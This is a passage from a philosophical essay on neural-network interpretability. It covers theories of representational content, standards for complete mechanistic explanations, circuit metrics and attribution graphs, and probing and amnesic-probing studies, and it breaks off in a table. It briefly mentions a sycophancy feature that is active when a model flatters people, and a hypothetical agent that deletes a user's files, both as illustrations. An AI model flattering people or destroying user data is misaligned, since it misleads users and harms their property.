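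On Nicholas Shea's account, as Harding summarises it, a component represents a property when it carries correlational information about that property, and this information helps to explain how the system performs a task function. A task function is a fairly robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. If the animal's way of responding persisted because it worked with dogs, the state represents dogs and misrepresents the horse.

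This makes content depend partly on history. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled contents at first, but thinks it would acquire them by interacting with its surroundings and learning from feedback. Shea's account can also apply to a language model, because the model has learned even though it never evolved.

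Shea's view applies unevenly to steering vectors. A vector found by numerical search may point somewhere the model's own activations never go. Such a vector has causal powers but no history of successful use, like Swampman when he first appears, so on Shea's view it could control the model without representing anything. A vector averaged from states the model produces while doing a task has a better claim to represent something. But function vectors, which are made this way, come from worked examples in a prompt, and Harding notes that it is unclear whether learning from a prompt counts as the type of stabilisation that fixes content.

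Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks content should not be tied to success at all. Yetman requires the information to enable robust behaviour related to what the state represents, whether that behaviour succeeds or fails. For example, someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but they are still using a map. A defender of Shea might answer that the map got its content from the people who drew it and used it properly. That answer is less helpful for a network state that has only ever had one purpose and has served it badly.

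### Content as a command

When the logit lens gives a blank reading, the researcher may have looked for the wrong type of content. The lens could reveal a direction that means "Paris", but the direction being studied might mean "give the capital".

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, uses Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list to explain the difference between directive and descriptive representations. When someone shops from the list, it is directive, and if the groceries don't match it, the mistake is in what they bought. When the list is an inventory of what someone has bought, it is descriptive, and a mismatch is a mistake in the list. Some simple representations are directive and descriptive at once. A hen's food call brings her chicks to the food and works properly only when there is food, so it amounts to both "come here now and eat" and "here's food now".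 The chicks don't have to combine a belief about food with a desire to eat, because the call leads directly to action.

A function vector fits this description quite well. When a prompt lists countries with their capitals, the model's state reflects what the examples have in common and leads the model to continue the pattern. The descriptive content would be "these are countries and their capitals", and the directive content would be "give the capital". The logit lens can't show either of these, because it only shows predictions of the next word.

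But this account of content may be too permissive. If a vector means "do T" whenever adding it makes the model do T, every successful steering vector has content by definition, and the content standard adds nothing to the intervention standard. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives a reason to resist this account. One SAE feature that researchers labelled "sycophancy" is active when the model flatters people. A person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy or even having the concept, and the feature may likewise reflect a disposition of the model rather than something it represents.

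*Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) distinguishes directive representations from triggers. A directive representation contributes to an outcome in a way that is "decouplable" from any particular behaviour, so the system can reach the same outcome by different means as conditions change. Ward calls a state like the heart's contractions a trigger. The contractions reliably distribute oxygen around the body, but it would be strange to describe them as a command to do so. Ward concludes that people should attribute directive content much more sparingly than they do.

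By this test, a vector that only raises the score of "Paris" is a trigger. One that yields "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy does better, although the toy network's gate also yields different outputs for different inputs, by one fixed route. A more demanding experiment would vary the form the answer must take. A researcher could add the vector while the model answers a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is the letter B, or a request for a full sentence in French. If the model still gives the capital in the form the prompt requires, the vector contributes to an outcome. If it outputs "Paris" where a letter should go, the vector is closer to a trigger.

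Saying that a vector has the directive content "give the capital" only restates the steering result unless it leads to further predictions. One is that when a prompt calls for a capital, the model's own activations should move along the vector without any intervention. Another is that the steered model's errors should fit the instruction. Answering "Sydney" for Australia follows the instruction but gets the fact wrong, whereas "kangaroo" would count against the proposed content. If these predictions hold, the hypothesis has survived some testing.

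This helps only to a point. The researcher got the phrase "give the capital" from the prompts used to build the vector. Someone who finds a direction by another route and can't summarise its effects can't get such a phrase from Millikan's distinction.

### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers makes the strongest demand for readable content. He argues that researchers need to identify propositional attitudes, each of which combines a proposition with the system's stance towards it, such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence. A list of active concepts leaves the proposition unclear, since "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when researchers know the proposition, they still need to know the system's stance, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or might have one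 as its goal.

Chalmers proposes thought logging, in which a system takes the computational facts about an AI and produces a running list of its attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. He doesn't require the AI to have a mind, since even a thermostat has a goal of 70 degrees in the loose sense he needs.

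He finds that the methods available in January 2025 each provide part of this:

| Method | What it offers | What a thought log would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, which restores parts of a corrupted run to find where a fact is stored | Evidence about use | Facts nobody chose in advance; goals and probabilities |
| Probing | Evidence about information, which interventions can strengthen | A way to train without known answers; attitudes other than belief |
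| Sparse autoencoders | A long list of features nobody had to specify | A way to combine concepts into propositions and attach attitudes |
| Written chains of thought | Propositions already in plain language | Faithfulness to the internal process, and completeness |

An intervention can change what a model says about a fact without showing that the edited state represents that fact. Researchers used causal tracing to find a middle layer that matters for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then edited that layer so the model put the tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see it, but when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers takes this fragility as a sign that the method hasn't found a robust representation of the proposition.

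Some of these gaps have since narrowed. Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders now turn activations into sentences, though the activations may not support what the decoder produces. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* adds known concepts to a model's activations and finds that the model can sometimes detect and name them itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies goals, which Chalmers found largely missing, by combining an agent's behaviour in a grid world with readings of its internal states.

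The case for wanting a log is clearest when two contents would produce the same steering result. Suppose subtracting a direction stops an agent from deleting a user's files. The direction might carry the goal of freeing disk space or the false belief that the files are duplicates. Telling the agent that the files are unique should also stop it if the direction carries the belief, but may not if it carries the goal. An interventionist can fairly reply that this is one more what-if question and that the researcher should run the experiment, but the idea for the experiment came from comparing the two proposed contents.

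Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that methods for finding belief-like states inside models are too fragile to rely on, and would start from behaviour instead. Chalmers accepts that an explanation in terms of the algorithm will often predict better than one in terms of beliefs and goals. He considers explanations of the second kind useful because people can follow them, and because they give reasons and capture generalisations that a list of computations would miss.

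### Structure without words

A network might also use distinctions that no human language expresses. Harding expects that some of the properties researchers have to control for will be quite "alien", not reducible to existing concepts at first glance. If so, a direction could have definite content and fail the content standard only because nobody has a word for it.

One reply is that people can extend their vocabulary. Chalmers wants a thought log to allow for propositions that neither our language nor the system's can express, perhaps with new notation that captures them imperfectly. For content as rich as visual experience, he suggests that a mathematical description of redness might substitute for the experience. In the toy network, for example, the later layer computes x + 10g − 10 on the way to the output. English has no word for this quantity, but anyone who has followed the formula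 understands it.

Harding mentions ways to look for such properties, including studying the geometry of the activation space and automatically searching for what the inputs that excite a neuron have in common. But a new name isn't enough. Calling something "feature 48,213" labels the vehicle without clarifying its content. A new term is useful if people who learn it can predict which fresh inputs will activate the direction and how the model will behave when the direction is changed. Those people would also meet much of the intervention standard, so the two standards are closest for properties that existing words describe least well.

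An incoherent list of tokens is weak evidence for an alien concept. A directive, a decoder suited to a different layer, or a mixture of several ordinary concepts would produce the same list. Researchers can at least test for a mixture by splitting the direction into parts. If it combines ordinary concepts, people should be able to name the parts, which should together account for the direction's effect. If the parts are no easier to name, and the behaviour appears only when all of them are present, an unfamiliar concept becomes a more serious possibility.

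## How complete a mechanistic explanation must be

A researcher who has established that a direction means "give the capital" still doesn't know how the later layers get from "France" to "Paris". Under the completeness standard, an explanation must also include those intermediate steps. Philosophers of biology have argued for about 25 years over how many such steps an explanation needs and how detailed they must be.

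### Entities, activities and organisation

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Their main example is how the voltage of a nerve cell rises. An electrical disturbance spreading along the cell turns a charged, corkscrew-shaped part of a protein in the cell's membrane, which opens a pore. Other parts of the protein then bend into the pore, and their charges make it selective for sodium. Sodium flows in and makes the inside of the cell less negative. The protein and the sodium are entities, and turning, opening and flowing are activities. The organisation is where the parts sit and the order in which they act.

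Machamer and colleagues hold that a complete description of a mechanism has no gaps between start and finish. If a mechanism runs A → B → C, the description must specify which activity each arrow stands for. A typical steering result falls well short of this standard. A researcher who adds a vector at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and looks at the answer after layer 32 treats the twenty layers in between as a single arrow, without specifying what happens in them.

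These categories carry over to neural networks fairly easily. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies them to an image classifier, where filters slide over the picture and detect simple patterns, ReLUs discard negative values, pooling merges neighbouring responses, and the last layer produces probabilities. This description fits every such classifier, but finding which components matter for a particular behaviour is harder, and single neurons are often poor candidates.

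Whether a steering result needs a mechanistic explanation depends on the question being asked. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) imagine that Anna's balloon pops because she has been heating it with a hair dryer. The ideal gas law, which links temperature to volume, helps to explain why it popped. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the same law only restates the fact in symbols. Likewise, "the researcher added the vector" explains why the model's answer changed but not how the model produced it. Adding that "the vector encodes the opposites function" doesn't explain this either. It is close to Siegel and Craver's example of saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue", or a power to cause sleep.

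### Deciding what is a part

Many parts of a network are irrelevant to a given behaviour, so a mechanistic explanation needs a rule for leaving them out. The best-known rule is mutual manipulability, which the philosopher Carl Craver proposed in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, we may treat a part as a component if intervening on it can change the whole and intervening on the whole can change it.

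In the toy network, the gate g passes because changing it changes which input the network returns, and instructing the network to do the other task changes g. The leftover copy r fails because it changes with x but has no effect on the output.

Critics argue that the second half of the rule makes no sense. Woodward's conditions require an intervention to affect the outcome only through the variable it targets, but nobody can change what a whole network is doing without also changing some of its parts, so the "effect" on the part would be built into the intervention. One way around this is to treat the second half as an ordinary experiment on the input, in which researchers change the prompt, observe the component, and check separately that the component affects the output. Interpretability researchers mostly do this already, though they don't always run both tests.

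### Sketches and the words that hide gaps

Few explanations in any science are complete. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, places them on a scale. The scale starts with a black box that only reproduces the behaviour. Next come mechanism sketches, which name some parts but have gaps, then schemata, which omit detail on purpose, and finally an ideally complete description that includes everything relevant.

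Visible gaps in an explanation do little harm, but what Craver calls filler terms, such as "encode", "process", "inhibit" and "represent", can hide gaps by giving the impression that somebody knows what the activity is. Circuit diagrams of language models contain many of these terms. "This layer processes the subject" may mean only that something happened there, whereas "This head moves the subject's name to the last position" describes an activity that researchers can check in the weights.

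The history of protein synthesis shows how long a gap in an explanation can remain. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that included the energy source and the site of assembly, but no step that would put the amino acids in the right order. James Watson's 1954 version added such a step, in which amino acids of different shapes would drop into matching holes along a strand of RNA. His proposal was intelligible but wrong. The RNA in ribosomes, where proteins form, turned out to be much the same in different species, so its holes could hardly produce such different proteins. Machamer and colleagues conclude that a mechanism can make a phenomenon intelligible without being the true one. A satisfying explanation of a circuit is therefore probably not enough to show that the explanation is correct.

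Craver therefore separates how-possibly models from how-actually models. Two sticks with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, first published in 2011, Kaplan and Craver turned this distinction into a requirement that a model of the brain explains something only if there is a plausible mapping between elements of the model and elements of the real mechanism. The explanation "a lookup table returns the answer" predicts every output of the toy network but fails this requirement, because no part of the network is a table.

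Craver defends all this, as an interventionist might, by arguing that explanations describing the mechanism are more useful for control because they show when a regularity will break down. His evidence includes an experiment by Daniel Povinelli in which chimpanzees had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of the seven learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. They kept doing this when Povinelli turned the tube over, although the trap was now on top and harmless. Their rule gave them some control over the tube, but they seem to have had no idea what the trap did.

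### Which details count

Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, reads Kaplan and Craver as holding something like the view that a model explains more as it includes more relevant detail about the mechanism. Craver rejects the cruder view that more detail is always better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points out that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists have good practical reasons to omit things. Siegel and Craver add that, under the mapping requirement, a model only has to reveal something about the mechanism, so the requirement sets a minimum.

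Craver and Kaplan's considered view, from 2020, is that a complete mechanism contains all and only the relevant factors. An explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than P′?", and a factor is relevant to that question if it makes a difference between P and P′. In the toy network with x = 3 and y = 5, the values of x and y are relevant to why the output is 5 rather than 3, but not to why the network returns its second input rather than its first, which depends on the gate and the two ReLUs. The copy r is relevant to neither question, so adding it would make the explanation longer but no more complete.

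Levy and Bechtel argue in *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms* that mechanists have put too much weight on the specifics of parts. Sometimes the pattern of connections explains how a mechanism behaves, and one can study that pattern with graph theory while ignoring what the parts are made of. For example, in a wiring pattern common in gene regulation, X switches on Y, and Z comes on only when X and Y are both on. Y takes a while to build up, so a brief burst of X ends before Z can respond, but a long one switches Z on. This works for any molecules wired this way.

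The two positions are closer than the dispute suggests. To explain why the cell ignores brief bursts, Craver and Kaplan need only the wiring and the delay, and can leave out the rest. Explaining why it ignores bursts shorter than some exact time requires reaction rates, which Levy and Bechtel's pattern doesn't contain. Boone and Piccinini argue in *Mechanistic Abstraction* that even ideally complete explanations don't require maximal detail, because abstraction is how one picks out the features that produce a general phenomenon.

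Neural networks provide a better argument against maximal detail than biology does. Biologists don't have a full list of a cell's molecules, but anyone can download the roughly eight billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B, which together with the architecture determine every output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the strange paradox of interpretability: people know everything about the network at the level of its implementation and still don't understand it. They see understanding as a kind of compression, though some kinds of compression, such as zipping a file, don't aid understanding.

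Their alternative is explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it predicts at each layer match the model's actual activations on some set of inputs. Matching the outputs alone is only behavioural faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness is an improvement, but a lot depends on the set of inputs, because an explanation can be faithful on every natural input and still fail when someone steers the model. Suppose someone explains the toy network as computing gx + (1 − g)y. For gates of 0 and 1, this gives the right output, and its two terms equal the two ReLU terms. At g = 0.5, with x = 3 and y = 5, it predicts 4, but the network returns 0.

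A complete explanation can reasonably be expected to specify a definite behaviour and a definite contrast. It should then trace a chain of parts and activities from the input to the output, in which every part has passed some test of relevance and no arrow is a filler term. The chain has to stop at some level of detail, and Machamer and colleagues allow each field to choose that level. Molecular biologists rarely go below chemical bonds. Interpretability researchers can stop at operations such as a dot product or a ReLU, because nobody finds those mysterious. The explanation should also predict what happens when someone changes the parts. If the claim is about steering, this includes changes that take the network outside its usual states.

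### Completeness as a number

Interpretability has its own definition of completeness, which is narrower but computable. It comes from Wang and colleagues' *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of the language model GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others stop the model from attending to "John", and others copy the remaining name to the output.

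Let F be the average score of the right name minus that of the wrong one. M is the whole model and C the circuit. To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences that contain no repeated name. They then asked for three properties:

- **Faithfulness.** The circuit alone should do about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
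- **Completeness.** For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| should be small.
- **Minimality.** For every head v in the circuit there should be some subset K without v for which |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large.

The symbol ∖ means "without". The completeness formula compares how well the circuit and the whole model perform after the same heads are removed from each. If the model performs much better than the circuit, it must be using something outside the circuit.

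The circuit did well on faithfulness. F was 3.56 for the model, and the circuit differed from it by 0.46, so 26 heads recovered 87% of the effect. Completeness is harder to establish because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets to check. Wang and colleagues got encouraging results when they tested random subsets and whole classes of heads, but a greedy search for the worst case found subsets where the circuit and model differed by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original effect. Some heads also contributed little by the minimality test. Wang and colleagues concluded that their account probably still had gaps, which seems right.

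The formula is also why the circuit includes several backup heads, which do little until someone disables the heads that normally copy the name. Leaving the backup heads out barely affects faithfulness, but it worsens the completeness score when K contains the heads they replace. Even a perfect completeness score would not show that anyone knows what the heads do. The entire model, taken as its own circuit, scores a perfect 0 on the first two formulas, and in that respect it resembles the list of weights.

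### What attribution graphs leave unexplained

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced attribution graphs, which use learned features, a finer unit than whole attention heads, and track how each feature contributes to the next on a single prompt. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to imitate what the MLPs write to the residual stream. The imitation is never perfect, so an error node for each layer and position holds the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's. Error nodes keep the graph's arithmetic correct, but like the black boxes in Craver's sketches, they stand for something unexplained, although their size is known.

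Two scores summarise how much of a graph consists of error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that one can trace back to the words of the prompt without passing through an error node. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or words, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

For example, suppose the output of a small graph gets 70% of its input from one feature, 10% directly from a word and 20% from an error node. The feature in turn gets 60% of its input from words and 40% from an error node. The replacement score is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.52. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) / 1.7, or about 0.72. The completeness score is higher because it gives partial credit for a node whose inputs are partly explained, while the replacement score excludes all influence that flows from an error node,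 even one early in the chain.

Neither score shows whether the real MLPs compute the way the transcoder does. Without its error nodes, the largest replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. The graphs also treat the attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain why a head attended to particular tokens. When the same group applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, it reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. To check individual claims, the researchers suppressed or boosted features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. That is a better test than either score, though it covers only the features they chose.

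### Necessary and sufficient circuits

One response to messy circuits is to train a model with cleaner ones. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing nearly all of a small transformer's weights to be zero. One of their tasks was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model detects the opening quotation mark, classifies it as single or double, and uses an attention head to copy the answer to the end of the string. The circuit was sufficient, because it still did the task when they removed the rest of the model, and necessary, because the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

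This is about as good as any completed explanation of a language model's behaviour, and a reader can trace every connection in it. But the models were small, and the training method made them much less efficient than ordinary ones, so it isn't clear how far the result extends to models not trained to be readable.

Necessity is especially hard to test in ordinary models, because counterweights like those Ahmad and colleagues found can make a component look dispensable. A component can also look necessary when it isn't, since removing a large enough piece of any network will break most of what the network does. A necessity result therefore means little unless it is compared with the effect of removing equally large pieces from elsewhere.

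Rabiza describes a more demanding test of sufficiency. Researchers at OpenAI studied how an image classifier detects curves, wrote down the algorithm they thought it used, and then implemented that algorithm from scratch in a new network. This is more demanding than removing the rest of the model, which keeps the circuit's original weights and any computation in them that the researchers missed.

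### Several circuits for one behaviour

All these tests ask whether a circuit is good enough. They don't ask whether another circuit would have been just as good. An invented network with two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, shows what can go wrong. It should return 1 when exactly one input is 1, and it has four hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), h₃ = a + b, h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

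The output is 1 if ½h₁ + ½h₂ + ½h₃ − h₄ is more than 0.4, and otherwise 0.

A researcher who keeps only h₁ and h₂ and sets the other units to 0 gets the right answer on all four inputs, and would report that the network checks whether either input is larger than the other. A researcher who keeps only h₃ and h₄ also gets every answer right, but would report that the network counts the inputs and rules out the case where both are on. Neither circuit works without both of its units. Both circuits are small and perfectly faithful, and both explanations are clear, but each explanation leaves out half of the mechanism.

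Wang and colleagues' completeness formula would show that the first circuit is incomplete, which a faithfulness test alone would not. Removing K = {h₁, h₂} leaves nothing of the first circuit, but the model still works. Only the circuit with all four units passes the completeness test.

Méloux and colleagues searched for such cases systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained networks on simple logical functions of this sort, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Multiple circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have multiple interpretations. When they began with an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms fitted, and one algorithm could fit in several places. So the problem doesn't come from noisy data or an incomplete search. Some of these differences may be harmless, since reading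 a unit's 0 as "true" and its 1 as "false" changes only the name of a logical operation. But the two explanations of h₁ to h₄ differ in more than names, because they predict different results when someone disables h₁ and h₂.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a case from a larger problem, in which two groups analysed the same algorithmic task and arrived at mechanisms for the same model that each seemed valid but were inconsistent with each other.

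To choose, they first set out what makes a mechanistic explanation valid. It has to be about the model itself rather than, say, the method for sampling its text. It also has to refer to real entities in the model, give a continuous causal chain from cause to phenomenon, and make predictions that could turn out false. A steering result alone can meet the other three conditions, but it doesn't give a causal chain.

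Among valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer those with more explanatory virtues, by which they mean properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They give most of them a formula. Accuracy is the probability of the observed data x given the explanation E. Fruitfulness is the same for data nobody had when they devised the explanation, and simplicity can mean few entities, a short description or a short program. Co-explanation measures how well E ties observations together:

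log [ P(x₁, x₂, … | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …) ]

Suppose explanation E implies that a vector works either on all four of a researcher's prompts or on none, with equal probability. Each success then has probability ½, and so do all four together. If the successes were independent, the probability of all four would be 1/16. The ratio of ½ to 1/16 is 8, so E scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An explanation that treated the prompts as independent would score 0.

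Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation E meets this condition if no small edit would raise log P(x | E) − k(E), its fit to the data x minus its complexity. For example, an exception for one awkward prompt should be removed if it improves the fit by 3 bits but lengthens the explanation by 10. They find that current methods tend to neglect simplicity, co-explanation and general laws. They see the most promise in compact proofs, where a proposed mechanism has to shorten a formal proof of how well the model performs.

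These formulas won't always favour the explanation people can understand. Suppose we use the same sum to compare a short account of a circuit with the complete list of weights. At 16 bits each, eight billion weights take up 128 billion bits, but they predict every output exactly. If the short account loses a tenth of a bit per prediction, the weights have the lower total after about 1.3 trillion predictions, and we can run the network for as many predictions as we like. Simplicity must therefore matter for some reason besides saving bits, presumably because people have to understand the explanation.

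Requiring a single correct explanation can also be too strict. Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists describe a cell or its molecules, depending on what they want to know, without supposing that one description must be false. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes similarly split the same activations into coarser or finer features, though researchers often treat this as a defect. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each supports prediction and manipulation. That is reasonable when the explanations describe the same process at different levels. But if two explanations predict different results from the same intervention, at least one is wrong about the result, and researchers should run the experiment to test them.

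## Probing studies of information that may not be used

Researchers can settle a disagreement between two explanations by experiment, but much of what they report about networks comes from reading activations without changing them, usually with a probe. High probe accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe may have learned the task from its own training examples or found information that the network carries but never uses.

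### What a probe can learn by itself

To measure how much a probe learns by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave it a second task that the language model could not have learned. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, every distinct word receives a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo has no reason to represent these labels, so the probe has to memorise which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang then define

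selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The more complex probe could have memorised almost any labelling of the same words, so its slightly higher accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo.

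Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one seems to represent a property best. The linear probe was a little more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can read a word's identity more easily from the first layer, which would help them on both tasks.

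Control tasks have also been criticised. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task has to label "love" as always a noun or always a verb, and that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Because the random label depends on the word, and activations contain the word's identity, a high control score can reflect what is easy to read from the activation as well as the probe's capacity to memorise.

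Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline for probing, but researchers now also adapt the control to the specific shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching with a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. The average margin for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.284 in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.

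Even a selective probe doesn't identify what the network uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that many probes can reach the same accuracy while picking out different directions, and that researchers have to intervene on those directions to learn whether any of them matters.

### Removing the information

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by erasing the property and checking whether the model gets worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to find a property in BERT's activations, then set each activation's coordinate along the classifier's direction to 0. They repeated this until no linear classifier could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Before any removal, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time. They measured its accuracy again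 after the removal and compared the result with the effect of removing an equal number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | BERT's accuracy after removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
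| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues studied six properties and found no correlation between how accurately probes detected a property and how much removing it hurt the model's performance. For example, probes detected phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did no harm.

BERT could see the word it was predicting in these tests, which makes the task unusually easy. When the word was hidden, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. So BERT may use phrase ends slightly when it has to work out a missing word, even if it doesn't use them when the word is visible.

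The original removal method was also rather destructive. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments. Erasing information about 45 detailed parts of speech took 765 projections, although BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions. This reduced BERT's accuracy to 14.6%, but the same number of random projections reduced it to 4.9%, so the drop was not evidence that BERT used part-of-speech information.

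Newer methods need far fewer projections. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. Erasing the same property this way took 45 projections and lowered BERT's accuracy to 65.4%, while 45 random projections left it at 93.9%. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, gave a similar result. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct labels back to BERT after the removal and retrained its output step, performance recovered almost completely. This suggests that losing the label information, rather than accidental damage, caused most of the drop.

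Amnesic probing remains useful with these methods and controls, but it removes only what a linear classifier can find. Suppose a property depends on whether two numbers in the activation have the same sign. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, no linear probe can read the property, so a linear method would remove nothing, even if the network used it all the time.

### Counting objects in images

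Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between the information that can be decoded from a model and the information it uses. They studied a model small enough to test layer by layer, a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count between one and ten black shapes. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes each as a token. An extra token, called CLS, collects information from the whole image and provides the answer. The model counted perfectly on both training and test images.

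Huang and Chang took an image containing objects A and B and made a second version without B. The model answered 2 for the first image and 1 for the second. They then copied the activation from the patch containing A in the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though object A was the same in both images. Copying in the other direction changed the answer from 2 to 1. The activation for A's patch evidently included information about the rest of the image.

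They also trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens. The results differed by layer and type of token:

| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Yes, over 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, about 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of images and found the same general pattern. They suggest that attention is still moving information from the object tokens to CLS in the middle layers, so later layers can overwrite a count patched into CLS. By the final layers, the answer in CLS is set, and CLS no longer takes in much from the object tokens. They call this account preliminary, but some of it follows from the architecture. Nothing reads the object tokens after the last layer, so patching them there can't affect the answer, however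 much information they contain.

The result for middle-layer object tokens is more surprising, but the probe had to distinguish ten counts after training on about 750 images, whereas the patch only had to change the model's answer from one count to another. A probe trained only to distinguish one object from two might have done much better. Huang and Chang's other examples do suggest that the count in these tokens was inaccurate. In an image with three objects, they removed two squares and left a rectangle. Copying the rectangle's activation from the original run raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3.

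A similar mismatch can occur in a language model. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examines a direction in Qwen3-VL-8B that had a very large effect under intervention, larger than any of 100 random directions of equal length. However, this direction was only 54.0% accurate at distinguishing navigation problems from Boolean-logic problems. Random directions averaged 82.5%, because the two kinds of problem use such different words that almost any direction separates them. Ranking directions by how well they identify the task would therefore have put the most influential one near the bottom.

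*Much Easier Said Than Done*, an older study of four image classifiers, reports only a weak relationship between the units that probes select and the units whose removal does damage. Selectivity combined with a unit's average activity predicted the damage better. Probes were still of some use for finding important units, probably because the two groups overlap.

### A readable variable that did not control behaviour

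Removing information from a network tests whether the network needs it, while steering tests whether adding it changes the output. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tried steering with the realisation effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of a share they haven't sold, than after a loss they have settled.

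Walsh and Barkett wrote matched pairs of prompts that left an outcome open in one version and settled it in the other. At layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, they averaged the activations over 756 pairs and subtracted the open average from the settled one. They then checked how often the settled prompt in a new pair lay further along this direction:

| New pairs | Number | Correct order |
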